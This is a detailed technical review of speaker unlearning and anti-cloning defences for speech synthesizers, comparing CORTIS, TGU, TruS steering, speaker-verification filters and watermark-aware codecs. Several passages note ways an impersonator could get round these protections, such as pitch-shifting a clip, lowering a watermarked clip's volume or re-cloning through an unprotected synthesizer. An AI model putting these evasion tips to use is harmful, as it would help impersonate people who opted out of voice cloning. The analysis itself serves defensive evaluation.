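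Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to zero-shot cloning, which is a general skill, so training that preserves it for retained speakers also restores it for forgotten ones. They call voice models "uniquely prone" to this problem, but a milder version seems to occur in language models too. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* describes later forgetting steps that partly undo earlier ones.

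Lee, Mai and colleagues reduced the drift with several add-on rules, and Kim and colleagues tried three of them on VoiceBox:

- Update normalisation adds a penalty for the total change in the weights since the previous request.
- Selective fine-tuning lets training change only the 30 percent of weights that matter most to the forgetting loss, judged by the size of the gradient times the weight.
- Merging makes the original model forget each person separately and then combines the resulting weight changes in one model. Kim and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because the provider would have to keep the original model.

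| After three requests | 1st speaker | 2nd speaker | 3rd speaker | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update normalisation | 0.638 | 0.555 | 0.106 | 0.580 |
| Selective fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.434 | 0.110 | 0.548 |
| Merging | 0.396 | 0.177 | 0.563 | 0.552 |

The penalty delayed relearning but did not prevent it. After the second request, the first speaker's score was 0.344, compared with 0.612 under plain TGU, but the third request raised it to 0.638. Because the penalty depends only on the size of a change, it does not specifically discourage changes that happen to restore a voice.

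Merging failed differently, in that the model never properly forgot the third speaker's voice. A result from the image study may explain this. When Lee, Mai and colleagues gradually moved a generator's weights from their original values to their values after erasure, many concepts looked unchanged until a certain point and then disappeared abruptly. Merging averages the weight changes for several speakers, so one speaker's change could be too small to reach that point.

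### Choosing which weights to change

CORTIS (Cumulative ORThogonal Identity Suppression) keeps TGU's loss but restricts which weights a request can change and in which directions they can move.

To choose the weights, CORTIS scores each one by its Fisher information. As van de Ven explains in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), this score measures how much the network's output would change if the weight changed slightly. For a weight w and a loss L, one common version is

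F = average over the clips of (∂L/∂w)².

If the gradient is +2 on one clip and −2 on another, the average gradient is 0, but F = (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The weight matters for both clips, even though their gradients have opposite signs.

CORTIS calculates F for the new speaker, for the retained speakers and for each earlier forgotten speaker, and combines the scores in a ratio:

(F_new + ε) / (max(F_retained, F_1, F_2, …) + ε).

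The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. Here are three invented weights, with ε left out.

| Weight | F, new speaker | F, retained | F, earlier speaker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

Weight B matters most for the new speaker, but it gets a low ratio because it matters even more for keeping the earlier speaker forgotten. Weight C also gets a low ratio, because retained speakers depend on it. Training can change only the 30 percent of weights with the highest ratios, and the rest stay frozen.

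Kim and colleagues measured how much the weights selected for the five speakers overlapped. For each pair of speakers, they divided the number of weights in both selections by the number in at least one, and got values between 0.05 and 0.20. They conclude that the selections are largely separate. Two random selections of 30 percent would give about 0.18, because they would share 9 percent of all weights and together cover 51 percent. The lowest values are therefore well below chance, but the highest is slightly above it. Overlap also becomes harder to avoid with more requests, because only three selections of 30 percent fit into a network without overlapping.

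The paper doesn't specify exactly how the team computed F, which anyone rebuilding the method would need to know. A common shortcut adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring, which would give 0 instead of 4 in the example above. In a test where an image classifier learned five tasks in turn, van de Ven got 84.9 percent accuracy with the exact calculation and 83.4 percent with the shortcut. The two methods also needed very different penalty strengths. CORTIS's ratio would mostly cancel out a uniform difference in scale, but not a difference in which weights score highest.

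### Choosing the direction

Within the selected weights, training could still reverse the changes that made the model forget an earlier speaker. CORTIS therefore removes part of every update.

Suppose the model has two weights and the next training update is (3, 4). An earlier request changed only the first weight, so its direction is (1, 0). The part of the new update along that direction is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which changes only the second weight and so can't reverse what the earlier request did.

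With many protected directions, all at right angles to each other and stored as the columns of a matrix U, the rule for an update δ is

δ ← δ − UUᵀδ.

To find these directions, CORTIS saves the gradient about 66 times during each request and reduces the saved gradients to the 40 directions that account for most of them. It then merges these with the directions from earlier requests into a set of fixed size, so the hundredth request would take no more work per step than the third. Because the size is fixed, weaker directions from early requests drop out as new ones arrive, and five requests may be too few to reveal any harm from this.

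The idea of projection comes from research on networks that learn one task after another. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. After the fifth version, accuracy on the first was 79.5 percent with projection and 60.6 percent without it. A network trained on all five together reached 93.2 percent. Projection protects old tasks imperfectly because the saved directions are exact only for the weights used to compute them, and the weights keep changing during training.

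Restricting the direction alone could let a later request restore a forgotten voice, but the choice of weights can help prevent this. Suppose copying the first speaker depends on the sum of two weights, and the first request could change only one of them. The saved direction then involves only that weight, so a later request could restore the voice by raising the other. But the other weight has a high Fisher score for the first speaker, so CORTIS is likely to freeze it.

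### Three requests, then five

| After request | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | | | | | 0.602 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.122 | | | | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.124 | | | 0.557 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.109 | 0.167 | 0.193 | | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.033 | 0.527 |

With both weight selection and projection, no forgotten speaker reached 0.20 at any stage. Without projection, the first two speakers were at 0.200 and 0.103 after the second request but rose to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third, so weight selection alone was not enough. The study has no run with projection alone.

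Forgetting made the model worse at cloning the retained speakers. Their SIM fell from 0.649 in the original model to 0.527 after five requests, a loss of 19 percent. SGU lost as much in the 2025 study and TGU lost only 3 percent, though the two studies differ in some settings. If SIM kept falling at its average rate between the first and fifth requests, it would drop below the pass mark of 0.46 at about the ninth request. This projection is rough because the decline was uneven, and Kim and colleagues describe the same numbers as a "near-flat segment".

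Results also seem to vary a lot from run to run. When the team saved 20, 30 or 40 directions per request, the retained speakers' SIM after three requests was 0.568, 0.476 and 0.557. There is no obvious reason for 30 to be much worse than both 20 and 40, so the low score is probably chance. Small differences between CORTIS and the other methods in the retained column therefore mean little. The forgotten speakers stayed below 0.19 in all three runs, so that result is more trustworthy. All of these runs used the same people in the same order.

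A more serious problem is that CORTIS trained far less than the methods it beat. After the first request, it ran for 1,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.000005. TGU ran for 10,000 steps at 0.00005 for every request, and the two add-on rules in the main comparison had similarly long training. Steps times learning rate, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, is therefore 100 times smaller for CORTIS. If protecting retained speakers is what revives old voices, a shorter run at a lower learning rate should revive them less, with or without Fisher scores and projection. The run without projection suggests that projection does contribute, if that run was equally short. Measuring how much CORTIS adds overall would require running plain TGU on the same short schedule.

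The study reports no listening test. Kim and colleagues' demo page has audio samples from the model after each request and lists the paper as under submission.

### Computing time

On two A100 graphics cards, the third request took 3.5 hours with CORTIS and 29 hours with TGU. Rerunning TGU on all three people's recordings took 87.5 hours, and this time would grow with every request.

The paper lists the CORTIS run at 3,000 steps in its compute table but gives 1,000 steps in the appendix for every request after the first. The run's time fits the appendix better. At TGU's pace of about 10.4 seconds per step, 1,000 steps take 2.9 hours, and the Fisher scores add half an hour, for a total of 3.4 hours. At the same pace, 3,000 steps would take about nine hours.

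So nearly all of the saving comes from the shorter run. Each CORTIS step is slightly slower than a TGU step, and CORTIS needs more memory, 49 gigabytes compared with TGU's 31. The first request still takes 10,000 steps.

### What the provider still keeps

CORTIS needs the Fisher scores and saved directions that the software computed from earlier speakers' recordings, but not the recordings themselves. Kim and colleagues rejected merging partly because it requires a stored model for each forgotten person, which they regard as a product of that person's data. The same objection applies to some extent to the scores and directions that CORTIS stores. Nobody has tested what these files reveal about a voice, and until someone does, a provider would have reason to guard them as carefully as the recordings.

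The teacher in TGU raises a similar question because the paper describes it as the pre-trained model, which can still clone everyone. If the provider needs that model for each new request, it has to keep a model that the second condition requires it to delete. Using the latest model as the teacher should avoid this, because the teacher only has to generate random voices from text. However, the variety of those voices might shrink with each request.

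### Requests from people who sound alike

The five speakers had clearly different voices. When Kim and colleagues averaged each person's embeddings and compared every pair, SIM ranged from −0.12 to 0.23. They present this as a strength of the test, since the requests cover a wide range of voices. But it also means the test doesn't show how CORTIS handles requests from two people who sound alike, which a service with hundreds of requests would receive.

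Projection could block the later request here. If the earlier direction in the two-weight example is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 0), the update (3, 4) lies entirely along it, and subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0), so the model can't change. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning (2023)* describes the same weakness in projection methods generally, which leave less room for each new task and have particular trouble when tasks have overlapping inputs. The Fisher ratio would make this harder by freezing the weights that both speakers depend on.

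On the other hand, the model may need less training to forget the second person. If forgetting the first person also made it worse at copying similar voices, it may already copy the second person badly. The study doesn't report how well the model copies retained speakers who sound like one of the five forgotten ones.

Lee, Mai and colleagues used projection to protect similar concepts when removing a concept from an image generator. After they removed one art style, the generator became worst at producing the styles whose names had the most similar embeddings. They then removed from each update the part that would affect a list of similar concepts, which preserved related styles and objects better than the other rules they tried. Developers could in principle do the same for a voice model, using directions computed from retained speakers with similar voices, but those directions might overlap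 heavily with the ones needed to forget the person.

### Recovery by further training

Someone might also deliberately restore a forgotten voice. In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues found that further training on ample audio of the forgotten people brought their voices back, but the model then copied other people badly. With about a minute of audio per person, the voices did not return. The 2026 study assumes an honest provider and does not test deliberate recovery, so there is no evidence yet on whether a voice suppressed by CORTIS is easier or harder to restore.

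## How a clip is recognised as a forgotten speaker's

The system can also copy a forgotten voice again without any further training. If it fails to recognise a clip as the forgotten speaker's, it copies the voice as it would anyone else's. If it mistakes a retained speaker's clip for the forgotten speaker's, the retained speaker can no longer clone their own voice.

A fine-tuned model, such as the VoiceBox trained with TGU, does the matching in its weights. It has no list of people, no stored examples and no adjustable threshold. The only way to find out whether it has recognised a clip is to generate speech from the clip and measure whose voice the output resembles.

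An outside check is a separate program that runs before the synthesizer. It uses a speaker verifier to compare the clip with stored examples of the forgotten speakers, and it blocks or replaces the clip if a similarity score exceeds a set threshold. The synthesizer doesn't have to change. A company could use such a check to enforce a list of people whose voices it refuses to clone.

### Which clips the fine-tuning studies tested

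In the 2025 VoiceBox study, Kim and colleagues tested the forgotten readers with other utterances from the same audiobook collection. Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained on 90% of each StyleTTS2 speaker's utterances and tested on the remaining 10%.

A forgotten speaker's test clips were therefore much like the training clips. In both, the person read a book aloud in English, probably with the same microphone in the same room. An impersonator is more likely to have a voicemail or a video with music in the background. Neither the 2025 VoiceBox study nor the StyleTTS2 study tested whether the model still recognises a forgotten speaker who uses another microphone, is in a noisy place, sounds angry, speaks another language or is ten years older. The VoiceBox test with added noise, in which the model repaired damaged recordings, used only retained speakers.

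This gap matters because VoiceBox also responds to the sound of the room. The network may distinguish ten readers from 7,000 others partly by the hum of a particular microphone, if that is easiest. A model that relied on the hum would do well on every published test but still copy a forgotten speaker's voice from a phone recording. SGU does extra damage to similar voices, which suggests that the voice itself plays some part, but the verifier that selected the similar-sounding clips may also respond to recording conditions.

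Part of this would be easy to check. Researchers could take the existing test clips, reduce them to telephone quality or add noise or echo, and give them to the original and modified models. They would need the original model's scores for comparison because a damaged clip gives a worse copy even without forgetting. If SIM on telephone-quality clips were 0.60 before forgetting and 0.55 after, the modified model would have largely failed to recognise the speaker. Testing the effects of emotion, age and language would require new recordings.

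An impersonator could also deliberately alter a clip, for example by raising its pitch a little, then clone the altered voice and lower the pitch of the result. This could work against either kind of matching, unless a shift large enough to avoid recognition also spoils the copy. Someone with a trained model could test this in an afternoon.

### The speaker filter in the StyleTTS2 study

Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models against an external filter built from the same WavLM verifier they used for scoring.

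1. Compute the cosine similarity between the incoming clip and every stored utterance of every forgotten speaker.
2. If any of these scores exceeds 0.86, treat the clip as a forgotten speaker's.
3. In that case, draw clips of retained speakers at random until one scores below 0.86, and give that one to the original StyleTTS2.

The ideal filter replaces clips in the same way but always identifies the speaker correctly. Each cell below gives the average SIM for retained speakers, then for forgotten speakers.

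| People on the list | Original model | Filter at 0.86 | Ideal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seen | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.63 |
| 15 seen | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.63 |
| 100 seen | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
| 1 unseen | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.61 |
| 15 unseen | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.68 |

With a single seen speaker on the list, the retained speakers' SIM fell from 0.87 to 0.63, which is what a stranger's voice scores, so the filter must have replaced nearly all of their clips. With one unseen speaker, their average SIM was slightly better, at 0.67. If a replaced clip scores 0.61 and an untouched one 0.87, the filter replaced about 77 percent of the retained speakers' clips in that case.

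The ideal filter left retained speakers at 0.87, so the problem comes from the matching, not from replacing clips. It did not show up in the other scores because the speech was still clear and natural, though in the wrong voice. With one seen speaker on the list, the retained speakers' WER was 2.47 with the filter and 2.75 without it, and predicted naturalness was 4.29 either way.

### Why the filter matched almost everyone

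Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that simple filtering at the verifier's default threshold is insufficient. They treated a clip as a forgotten speaker's if it matched any one stored utterance, and this rule probably harmed the results as much as the threshold did.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often false matches would occur. If the scores of strangers' voices and of good copies follow normal distributions with equal spread, the ideal filter's AUC of 0.90 implies a standard deviation of about 0.13, and a comparison between two strangers exceeds 0.86 about 4 percent of the time. A filter with one stored utterance would then wrongly replace about 4 percent of retained clips. With 100 stored utterances from the same person, the chance that a retained clip matches at least one is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98 percent. The true figure would be lower because comparisons with one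 person's utterances aren't independent, but an error rate that is tolerable with one stored utterance can still make the filter useless with many.

Averaging each person's embeddings into one profile would reduce the number of comparisons, but the threshold would also have to change. An average contains less of the random variation between clips, so it scores higher with everybody. Max-FSSIM, which is based on such averages, was 0.91 for the original model with 15 seen people on the list and 0.94 with 100. At a threshold of 0.86, a typical voice would therefore match somebody else's profile on a list of only 15.

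Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested only one verifier, at one threshold, so while their result is good evidence that a default setting can fail completely, it is weak evidence against outside checks in general.

### False matches on a long list

Even a well-tuned filter is more likely to produce a false match as the list grows. If a retained speaker's clip has a 1 percent chance of matching any given person on the list, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n people. That is about 10 percent for a list of 10, 63 percent for 100, and nearly 100 percent for 1,000.

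An error rate of about 1 percent is realistic for clean audiobook recordings. In the 2025 VoiceBox study's sample of real recordings, a threshold of 0.34 would misclassify about 1.2 percent of same-speaker comparisons and 1.2 percent of different-speaker comparisons, assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed with the published quartiles. At that rate, the chance of at least one false match across 100 people is 70 percent.

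The provider can raise the threshold as the list grows, but the filter then misses more clips of forgotten speakers. The table, calculated from the same two distributions, shows the threshold that keeps the total false-match rate at 1 percent.

| People on the list | Threshold needed | Forgotten speakers' clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 25% |

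These figures are probably optimistic. The lower rows depend on how often strangers reach very high scores, and 100 pairs are too few to measure that. All the recordings came from people reading books aloud, and a noisy three-second clip is harder to match. Two close relatives would also exceed a threshold of 0.50 far more often than two random readers.

False matches also tend to fall on the same people. Two listed people who sound alike will match many of the same clips, so the total false-match rate should be lower than it would be if matches were independent. But someone with a common kind of voice may match several people on the list and fail the filter every time, while someone with an unusual voice may never be affected.

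Even a total false-match rate of 1 percent can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose a service with 100 people on its list receives 100,000 clips, of which 100 come from listed people. At the rates in the table, it blocks 87 of the listed people's clips and about 1,000 clips from other people, so 92 percent of the blocked clips are from people who are not on the list.

### How accurate a filter would have to be

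These error rates look bad until one compares them with the fine-tuned models. The ideal filter for 100 people has an AUC of 0.91, which means that a copy of the right voice scores higher than a stranger's voice 91 percent of the time. Suppose a real filter makes the wrong choice on a share e of retained clips and on the same share of forgotten ones. If both choices are right, the retained output has the higher SIM with a probability of 0.91. If one is wrong, both outputs are copies or both are strangers' voices, and the probability is about 0.5. If both are wrong, it is 0.09. Adding these up gives

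AUC = 0.91(1 − e)² + 0.5 · 2e(1 − e) + 0.09e² = 0.91 − 0.82e.

The best fine-tuned StyleTTS2 for 100 people, EGP with the triplet loss, had an AUC of 0.64. A filter would match that if it were wrong about a third of clips (e = 0.33). For 15 people, the best fine-tuned model had an AUC of 0.77, which a filter would match with an error rate of 17 percent. With the rates in the table above for 100 people (1 percent false matches and 13 percent misses), the same reasoning gives an AUC of about 0.85.

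So by this measure, a moderately good outside check should do better than fine-tuning at the scale where fine-tuning failed. The calculation assumes that error rates are the same for the clips people submit as for clean readings, which is doubtful, but the fine-tuned models were also given clean clips.

### TruS: steering the model during generation

TruS, a method Lee and colleagues published for F5-TTS in January 2026, changes the network's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) as the model generates speech, and leaves the weights unchanged. F5-TTS, like VoiceBox, uses flow matching, so it generates each utterance in several steps, and each step runs through all the layers.

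1. Give the network clips of a number of retained speakers and average their activations. The result, which Lee and colleagues call an ID-prototype, stands for a voice that belongs to nobody in particular. They tried 10, 30 and 50 speakers and chose 30 as the best balance.
2. Give it a clip of the listed person and subtract the prototype from the activations. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction d that represents what sets this person apart.
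3. Choose the layers and steps at which to intervene, using a cut-off calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the comparison scores. A cut-off one standard deviation above the mean suppressed the voice more than one at or below the mean.
4. At those points, remove the part of the activations a that lies along d, as CORTIS does with weight updates:

a ← a − (a · d)d.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The prototype is (2, 1) and the listed person's clip gives (6, 4), so the difference is (4, 3) and d is (0.8, 0.6). Activations of (3, 1) then become (0.6, −0.8), which has no component along d, the direction that identified the person. The method leaves the component at right angles to d unchanged, which is meant to preserve rhythm and emotion.

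SIM fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for speakers in F5-TTS's training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for unseen ones, a 27 percent loss in both cases. The similar results make sense because TruS computes the direction from a clip and never uses the training data. On the scale of the VoiceBox studies, 0.477 would still fall within the range for two recordings of one person, though SIM scores from different verifiers aren't directly comparable.

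If the clip's speaker is identified correctly, retained speakers' voices should be unaffected, because TruS doesn't steer when the clip is theirs. The SIM scores above measure how steering changes a listed person's voice, so they don't show how often a system would steer a retained speaker's voice or fail to steer a listed one's. In practice, TruS needs a separate system to check who is speaking first, and that check has the same problems with thresholds and long lists.

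A false match does less harm with steering than with a filter, which gives the wrongly matched person somebody else's voice. Steering removes only the part of that person's activations along d, which is small for someone who sounds nothing like the listed speaker. Someone with nearly the same voice could lose almost as much as the listed speaker does.

### Training the matcher

A system can also be trained directly to match voices against a separate list of speakers. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes this for a model that transcribes conversations and should leave out whatever an opt-out speaker says. The system averages features from a few short samples of each opt-out speaker's voice into a stored embedding. A small network then scores each brief frame of the conversation against every embedding, and the system uses the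 largest score to suppress the words in that frame. The network learns to do this from training conversations in which labels mark the frames where an opt-out speaker is talking.

The operator can change the list by supplying different samples, without further training. A voice synthesizer could use a similar component to decide whether to copy a clip, and its developers could train that component on noisy and emotional speech. Taking the largest score over everyone on the list still makes a false match more likely with each person added.

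### Recognising a mark instead of a voice

Every method so far has to judge how similar two voices are. *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) avoids that judgment by training a synthesizer to reject clips that carry a watermark, an inaudible signal that speakers add to their recordings before publishing them. Two people with identical voices are not a problem, because only one of them has watermarked the recording.

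They used VALL-E, a speech synthesizer that first converts the prompt to a sequence of codes with a network called a codec. They trained the codec on equal numbers of marked and unmarked recordings, to reproduce the unmarked ones and output silence for the marked ones. They then trained VALL-E on the codes for ordinary speech. Given a marked clip, the codec produces codes close to those for silence, so VALL-E has little to copy.

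| Prompt | WER | SIM | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VALL-E, unmarked | 14.1 | 0.88 | 3.74 |
| Watermark-aware, unmarked | 15.0 | 0.85 | 3.64 |
| Watermark-aware, marked | 51.0 | 0.74 | 1.27 |

The model still copied unmarked voices almost as well as before. From marked clips, it produced speech in which a recogniser got half the words wrong, but a speaker similarity (SIM) score of 0.74 suggests that the speech retained some of the speaker's voice.

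Zhao and colleagues also tried to destroy the mark with 14 kinds of edit, such as added noise, filtering and compression. Averaged over the edited and unedited clips, the codec was right 89 percent of the time, and it never rejected an unmarked clip. Its weak point was reduced volume, which cut accuracy to 53.5 percent. Since half of the test clips were unmarked and all of those passed, the codec caught only about 7 percent of the marked ones. Cloning from quieter marked clips gave a SIM of 0.81 and a WER of 31.9, against 0.85 and 18.2 for quieter unmarked clips. Anyone can turn down the volume, so this problem deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It looks fixable, because AudioSeal, the separate detector made for the same watermark, was right 96 percent of the time on the quieter clips.

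The method misses any recording without a watermark, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and any recording with a type of watermark that the codec wasn't trained on. It therefore misses everything a person published before they started using watermarks and any recording of them made by others, such as a fraudster's recording of a phone call.

Watermarks can also disappear by accident. *CRAW* (2026) points out that phone and video services routinely process speech before delivering it, and reports that existing watermarks fail almost completely after a neural codec or a noise remover has processed the audio. Zhao and colleagues' system was still right 93.5 percent of the time after compression with one such codec, EnCodec, but they had included EnCodec compression in its training.

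Someone could also copy a marked clip with an unprotected synthesizer and use the unmarked result as a new prompt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceMark*, designed a watermark to survive this. They put it in the features that represent the speaker, which a synthesizer must reproduce to copy the voice, and detected it with over 95 percent accuracy after cloning, compared with around 50 percent for earlier watermarks. They meant it for tracing existing clones. A synthesizer that detected the mark could also refuse the clone as a prompt, though nobody seems to have combined the watermark with such a refusal.

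### Inside the weights or outside

The main argument for building forgetting into a model's weights is that users can't delete it. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone who runs it can remove a filter by deleting a few lines of code. Zhao and colleagues reject a simple "if-else" check on the prompt for this reason. Lertpetchpun and colleagues make the same objection to filters and to methods such as TruS that act only during generation. Kim and colleagues add that attackers can recover a voice from filtered data by other means, including fine-tuning. In their own tests, however, fine-tuning on enough audio also brought back a voice that TGU had suppressed.

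Zhao and colleagues hope to get the same durability by building their check into the codec. They argue that an attacker who swapped in an ordinary codec would have to retrain VALL-E at considerable cost, because the two codecs use different codes. But their supporting figure compares codes for marked and unmarked speech in their own codec, and they didn't test the swap.

None of this matters much for a company that runs the synthesizer on its own servers, where users can't change the code. Users can still disguise a clip, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues cite research on fooling speaker recognition this way. Otherwise, it is hard to do better than an outside check in this setting. The company can add a person within minutes, whereas TGU needed more than a day, and can remove someone who has changed their mind. It can replace the verifier when a better one appears and count its errors on real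 requests. It could also publish a fine-tuned model while checking clips against a list on its own servers.

The company has to keep voice data for as long as it uses the list. The deletion rule in Kim and colleagues' 2026 study would exclude a filter that stores utterances. An embedding takes up much less space and doesn't contain the words, but it is meant to identify the person, so someone who wants a company to hold nothing about their voice may see little difference between an embedding and a recording. Other people may prefer a stored embedding to a model that forgets them unreliably, and a company could ask people which they prefer.

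The two approaches differ most when the system mistakes a retained speaker for a forgotten one. Suppose a service won't clone a woman's voice because she sounds like her sister, who is on the list. With an outside check, an employee can look up which entry she matched and the score, have her read a random sentence to prove who she is, and make an exception for her account while still blocking her sister's voice for everyone else. A fine-tuned model has no entry to look up and treats the same clip the same way for every user, so the company would have to train it again on her recordings, which might restore some of its ability to clone her sister's voice.

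## Why the same training gives different results on different models and measures

So far, only one study has directly tested whether TGU works as well on another synthesizer as it did on VoiceBox, and the results are discouraging. Lee and colleagues rebuilt SGU and TGU for F5-TTS to compare them with TruS, their steering method, and trained that model to forget ten speakers.

| F5-TTS | SIM, forgotten | SIM, retained | WER, forgotten | WER, retained |
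|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36 | 1.95 |
| Fine-tuned on other speakers | 0.656 | 0.654 | 3.13 | 2.07 |
| SGU | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70 | 2.12 |
| TGU | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03 | 2.21 |

On VoiceBox, TGU lowered the forgotten speakers' SIM from 0.708 to 0.169 and the retained speakers' SIM by 3 percent. On F5-TTS, after 430 hours of training on two graphics cards, TGU had lowered SIM by 22 percent for the forgotten speakers and 19 percent for the retained speakers, so it affected both groups almost equally. SGU suppressed the forgotten voices on F5-TTS, but it also lowered the retained speakers' SIM by 57 percent, three times the reduction on VoiceBox.

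In the control run (second row), Lee and colleagues trained F5-TTS further without making it forget anyone, and the retained speakers' SIM fell by only 0.024. Unless the TGU run had many more steps than the control, further training by itself explains little of the harm.

### Text without timing

VoiceBox receives a speech-sound label for every frame. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) leaves these labels out and gives the network the characters of the text, followed by filler symbols until the input is as long as the spectrogram. For a six-second recording of an 80-character sentence, the network receives the 80 characters and then about 480 fillers, and it has to determine when to pronounce each character.

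TGU would fail on F5-TTS if the model couldn't speak from text alone, because TGU's teacher has to do this. Chen and colleagues tested this for other reasons, using small versions of F5-TTS trained on 945 hours of Mandarin. WER was 3.22 without a prompt, better than the 4.17 with one. SIM with the real speaker's recording was 0.21 without a prompt, compared with 0.54 with one. The model therefore spoke clearly but in a different voice, as TGU's teacher must. The large model that Lee and colleagues used could behave differently, and nobody has measured how varied its random voices are. Still, an inability to speak without a prompt is an unlikely cause.

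Timing is a more plausible explanation. VoiceBox's teacher follows the frame labels of the forgotten speaker's recording, so both say the same words at the same moments. F5-TTS's teacher receives only the text and the total length, so its pace can differ from the recording's. For example, the forgotten speaker might take two seconds to say "on Monday the shop" while the teacher takes one and a half. If the student receives the first two seconds of the recording and has to restore the rest, its target starts half a second after the teacher has said "shop", and any words in between are missing. Training on such examples teaches the student to skip words, which may be why WER for forgotten speakers rose more with TGU than with SGU.

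Skipped words wouldn't preserve a voice, but the mismatch could also let the student avoid learning whose voice to ignore. In every training example, the student receives the clean audio around the blank and a mixture of noise and target speech that covers the whole utterance. For a retained speaker, both come from the same recording. For a forgotten speaker, the clean audio comes from the speaker, but the mixture contains the teacher's utterance. The student can compare the two where they overlap and, if the speech doesn't match, identify a forgetting example regardless of who is speaking.

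On VoiceBox, the clip and the teacher's utterance differ only in the voice. On F5-TTS, the words are also misaligned, so the mismatch is much easier to detect. But when a user submits a clip, there is no teacher's utterance to compare it with. A student that had relied on the comparison couldn't distinguish a forgotten speaker's clip from anyone else's, and would treat the two groups about equally, as the F5-TTS model did. SGU's examples have no such mismatch, because the clean audio and the mixture come from the same joined recording, and SGU did suppress the forgotten voices.

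This explanation is a conjecture based on the published formulas. One could test it by retraining with pure noise in place of the mixture wherever the student already has clean audio, in both kinds of example. If TGU then worked on F5-TTS, the comparison was probably the problem.

### Data, settings and the choice of baseline

The two models also learned from different recordings. VoiceBox was trained on LibriHeavy, a collection of audiobooks, and F5-TTS on Emilia, a collection of speech "in the wild". One person's clips probably vary more in Emilia, which would make a forgotten speaker harder to recognise. SGU's score of 0.106 on the same speakers suggests that they could be recognised, though SGU also ignored many retained speakers' clips. Emilia might also list one person under two labels, and the retention loss would then train the model to copy a voice it was supposed to forget. Nobody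 has checked either possibility.

The training data could also explain some of the harm to retained speakers. Both teams tested retention on LibriSpeech audiobooks. The retention loss for VoiceBox used similar recordings, but the one for F5-TTS used the Emilia dataset and may therefore have protected audiobook readers less well.

Lee and colleagues report the training time of their reruns but not the number of steps, the learning rates or the loss weights. The run was probably long enough. In the 2026 VoiceBox experiments, TGU took about 10.4 seconds per step on two faster cards. At that pace, the reported 430 hours would cover about 148,000 steps, close to the 145,000 of the 2025 study. Even if the slower cards completed fewer steps, the forgotten speakers' SIM on VoiceBox fell within the first tenth of training.

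The settings for generating speech may matter more. By default, F5-TTS uses a guidance strength of 2, compared with 0.7 in the VoiceBox experiments, so guidance multiplies the influence of the text and prompt by 3 instead of 1.7. If training left a trace of the forgotten voice in the predicted velocity, guidance would amplify it by the same factor. F5-TTS also takes half of its steps in the first 29 percent of the path from noise to speech, where Chen and colleagues found that the prompt and text have the most effect. If TGU's training examples were spread evenly along the path, only 29 percent of them would cover this part. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they kept these defaults. Regenerating the test clips with other settings would require no further training.

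The TruS team also had an interest in the outcome, since it was comparing TGU with its own method. On F5-TTS, TruS lowered the forgotten speakers' SIM to 0.477, which is better than TGU's 0.510 but much worse than the 0.169 TGU achieved on VoiceBox. The TruS team used the original team's released code, and nothing suggests that it handicapped TGU deliberately, but it doesn't describe any attempt to tune TGU for F5-TTS. The original team hasn't responded to the result. In May 2026, four months after the rerun appeared, Kim and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, researchers had studied speaker unlearning only on VoiceBox.

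Testing TGU on a small F5-TTS trained on LibriTTS could help show whether the model or the training data explains TGU's failure on the F5-TTS trained on Emilia. Chen and colleagues trained such a model in only about 40 hours on eight H100 cards, and it copied LibriSpeech readers with a SIM of 0.60. The VoiceBox that Kim and colleagues trained on LibriTTS in 2025 scored 0.61, and TGU suppressed the forgotten voices in that model. If TGU also failed on the small F5-TTS, Emilia couldn't be the cause.

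### Two scores for one experiment

Results can differ even when the model and the research group are the same. In 2025, Kim and colleagues reported that SIM for retained speakers fell from 0.649 to 0.586, a loss of 10 percent, after SGU made VoiceBox forget one person. In 2026, Kim and colleagues reported a fall to 0.479, a loss of 26 percent, for what appears to be the same experiment.

The TGU results for one speaker are identical in the 2025 and 2026 papers: 0.624 for retained speakers, 0.164 for the forgotten one, and WERs of 2.3 and 2.5. Two separate training runs would almost never agree this closely, so the 2026 paper probably repeats the 2025 measurement rather than replicating it. The team may therefore have measured SGU and TGU under different conditions.

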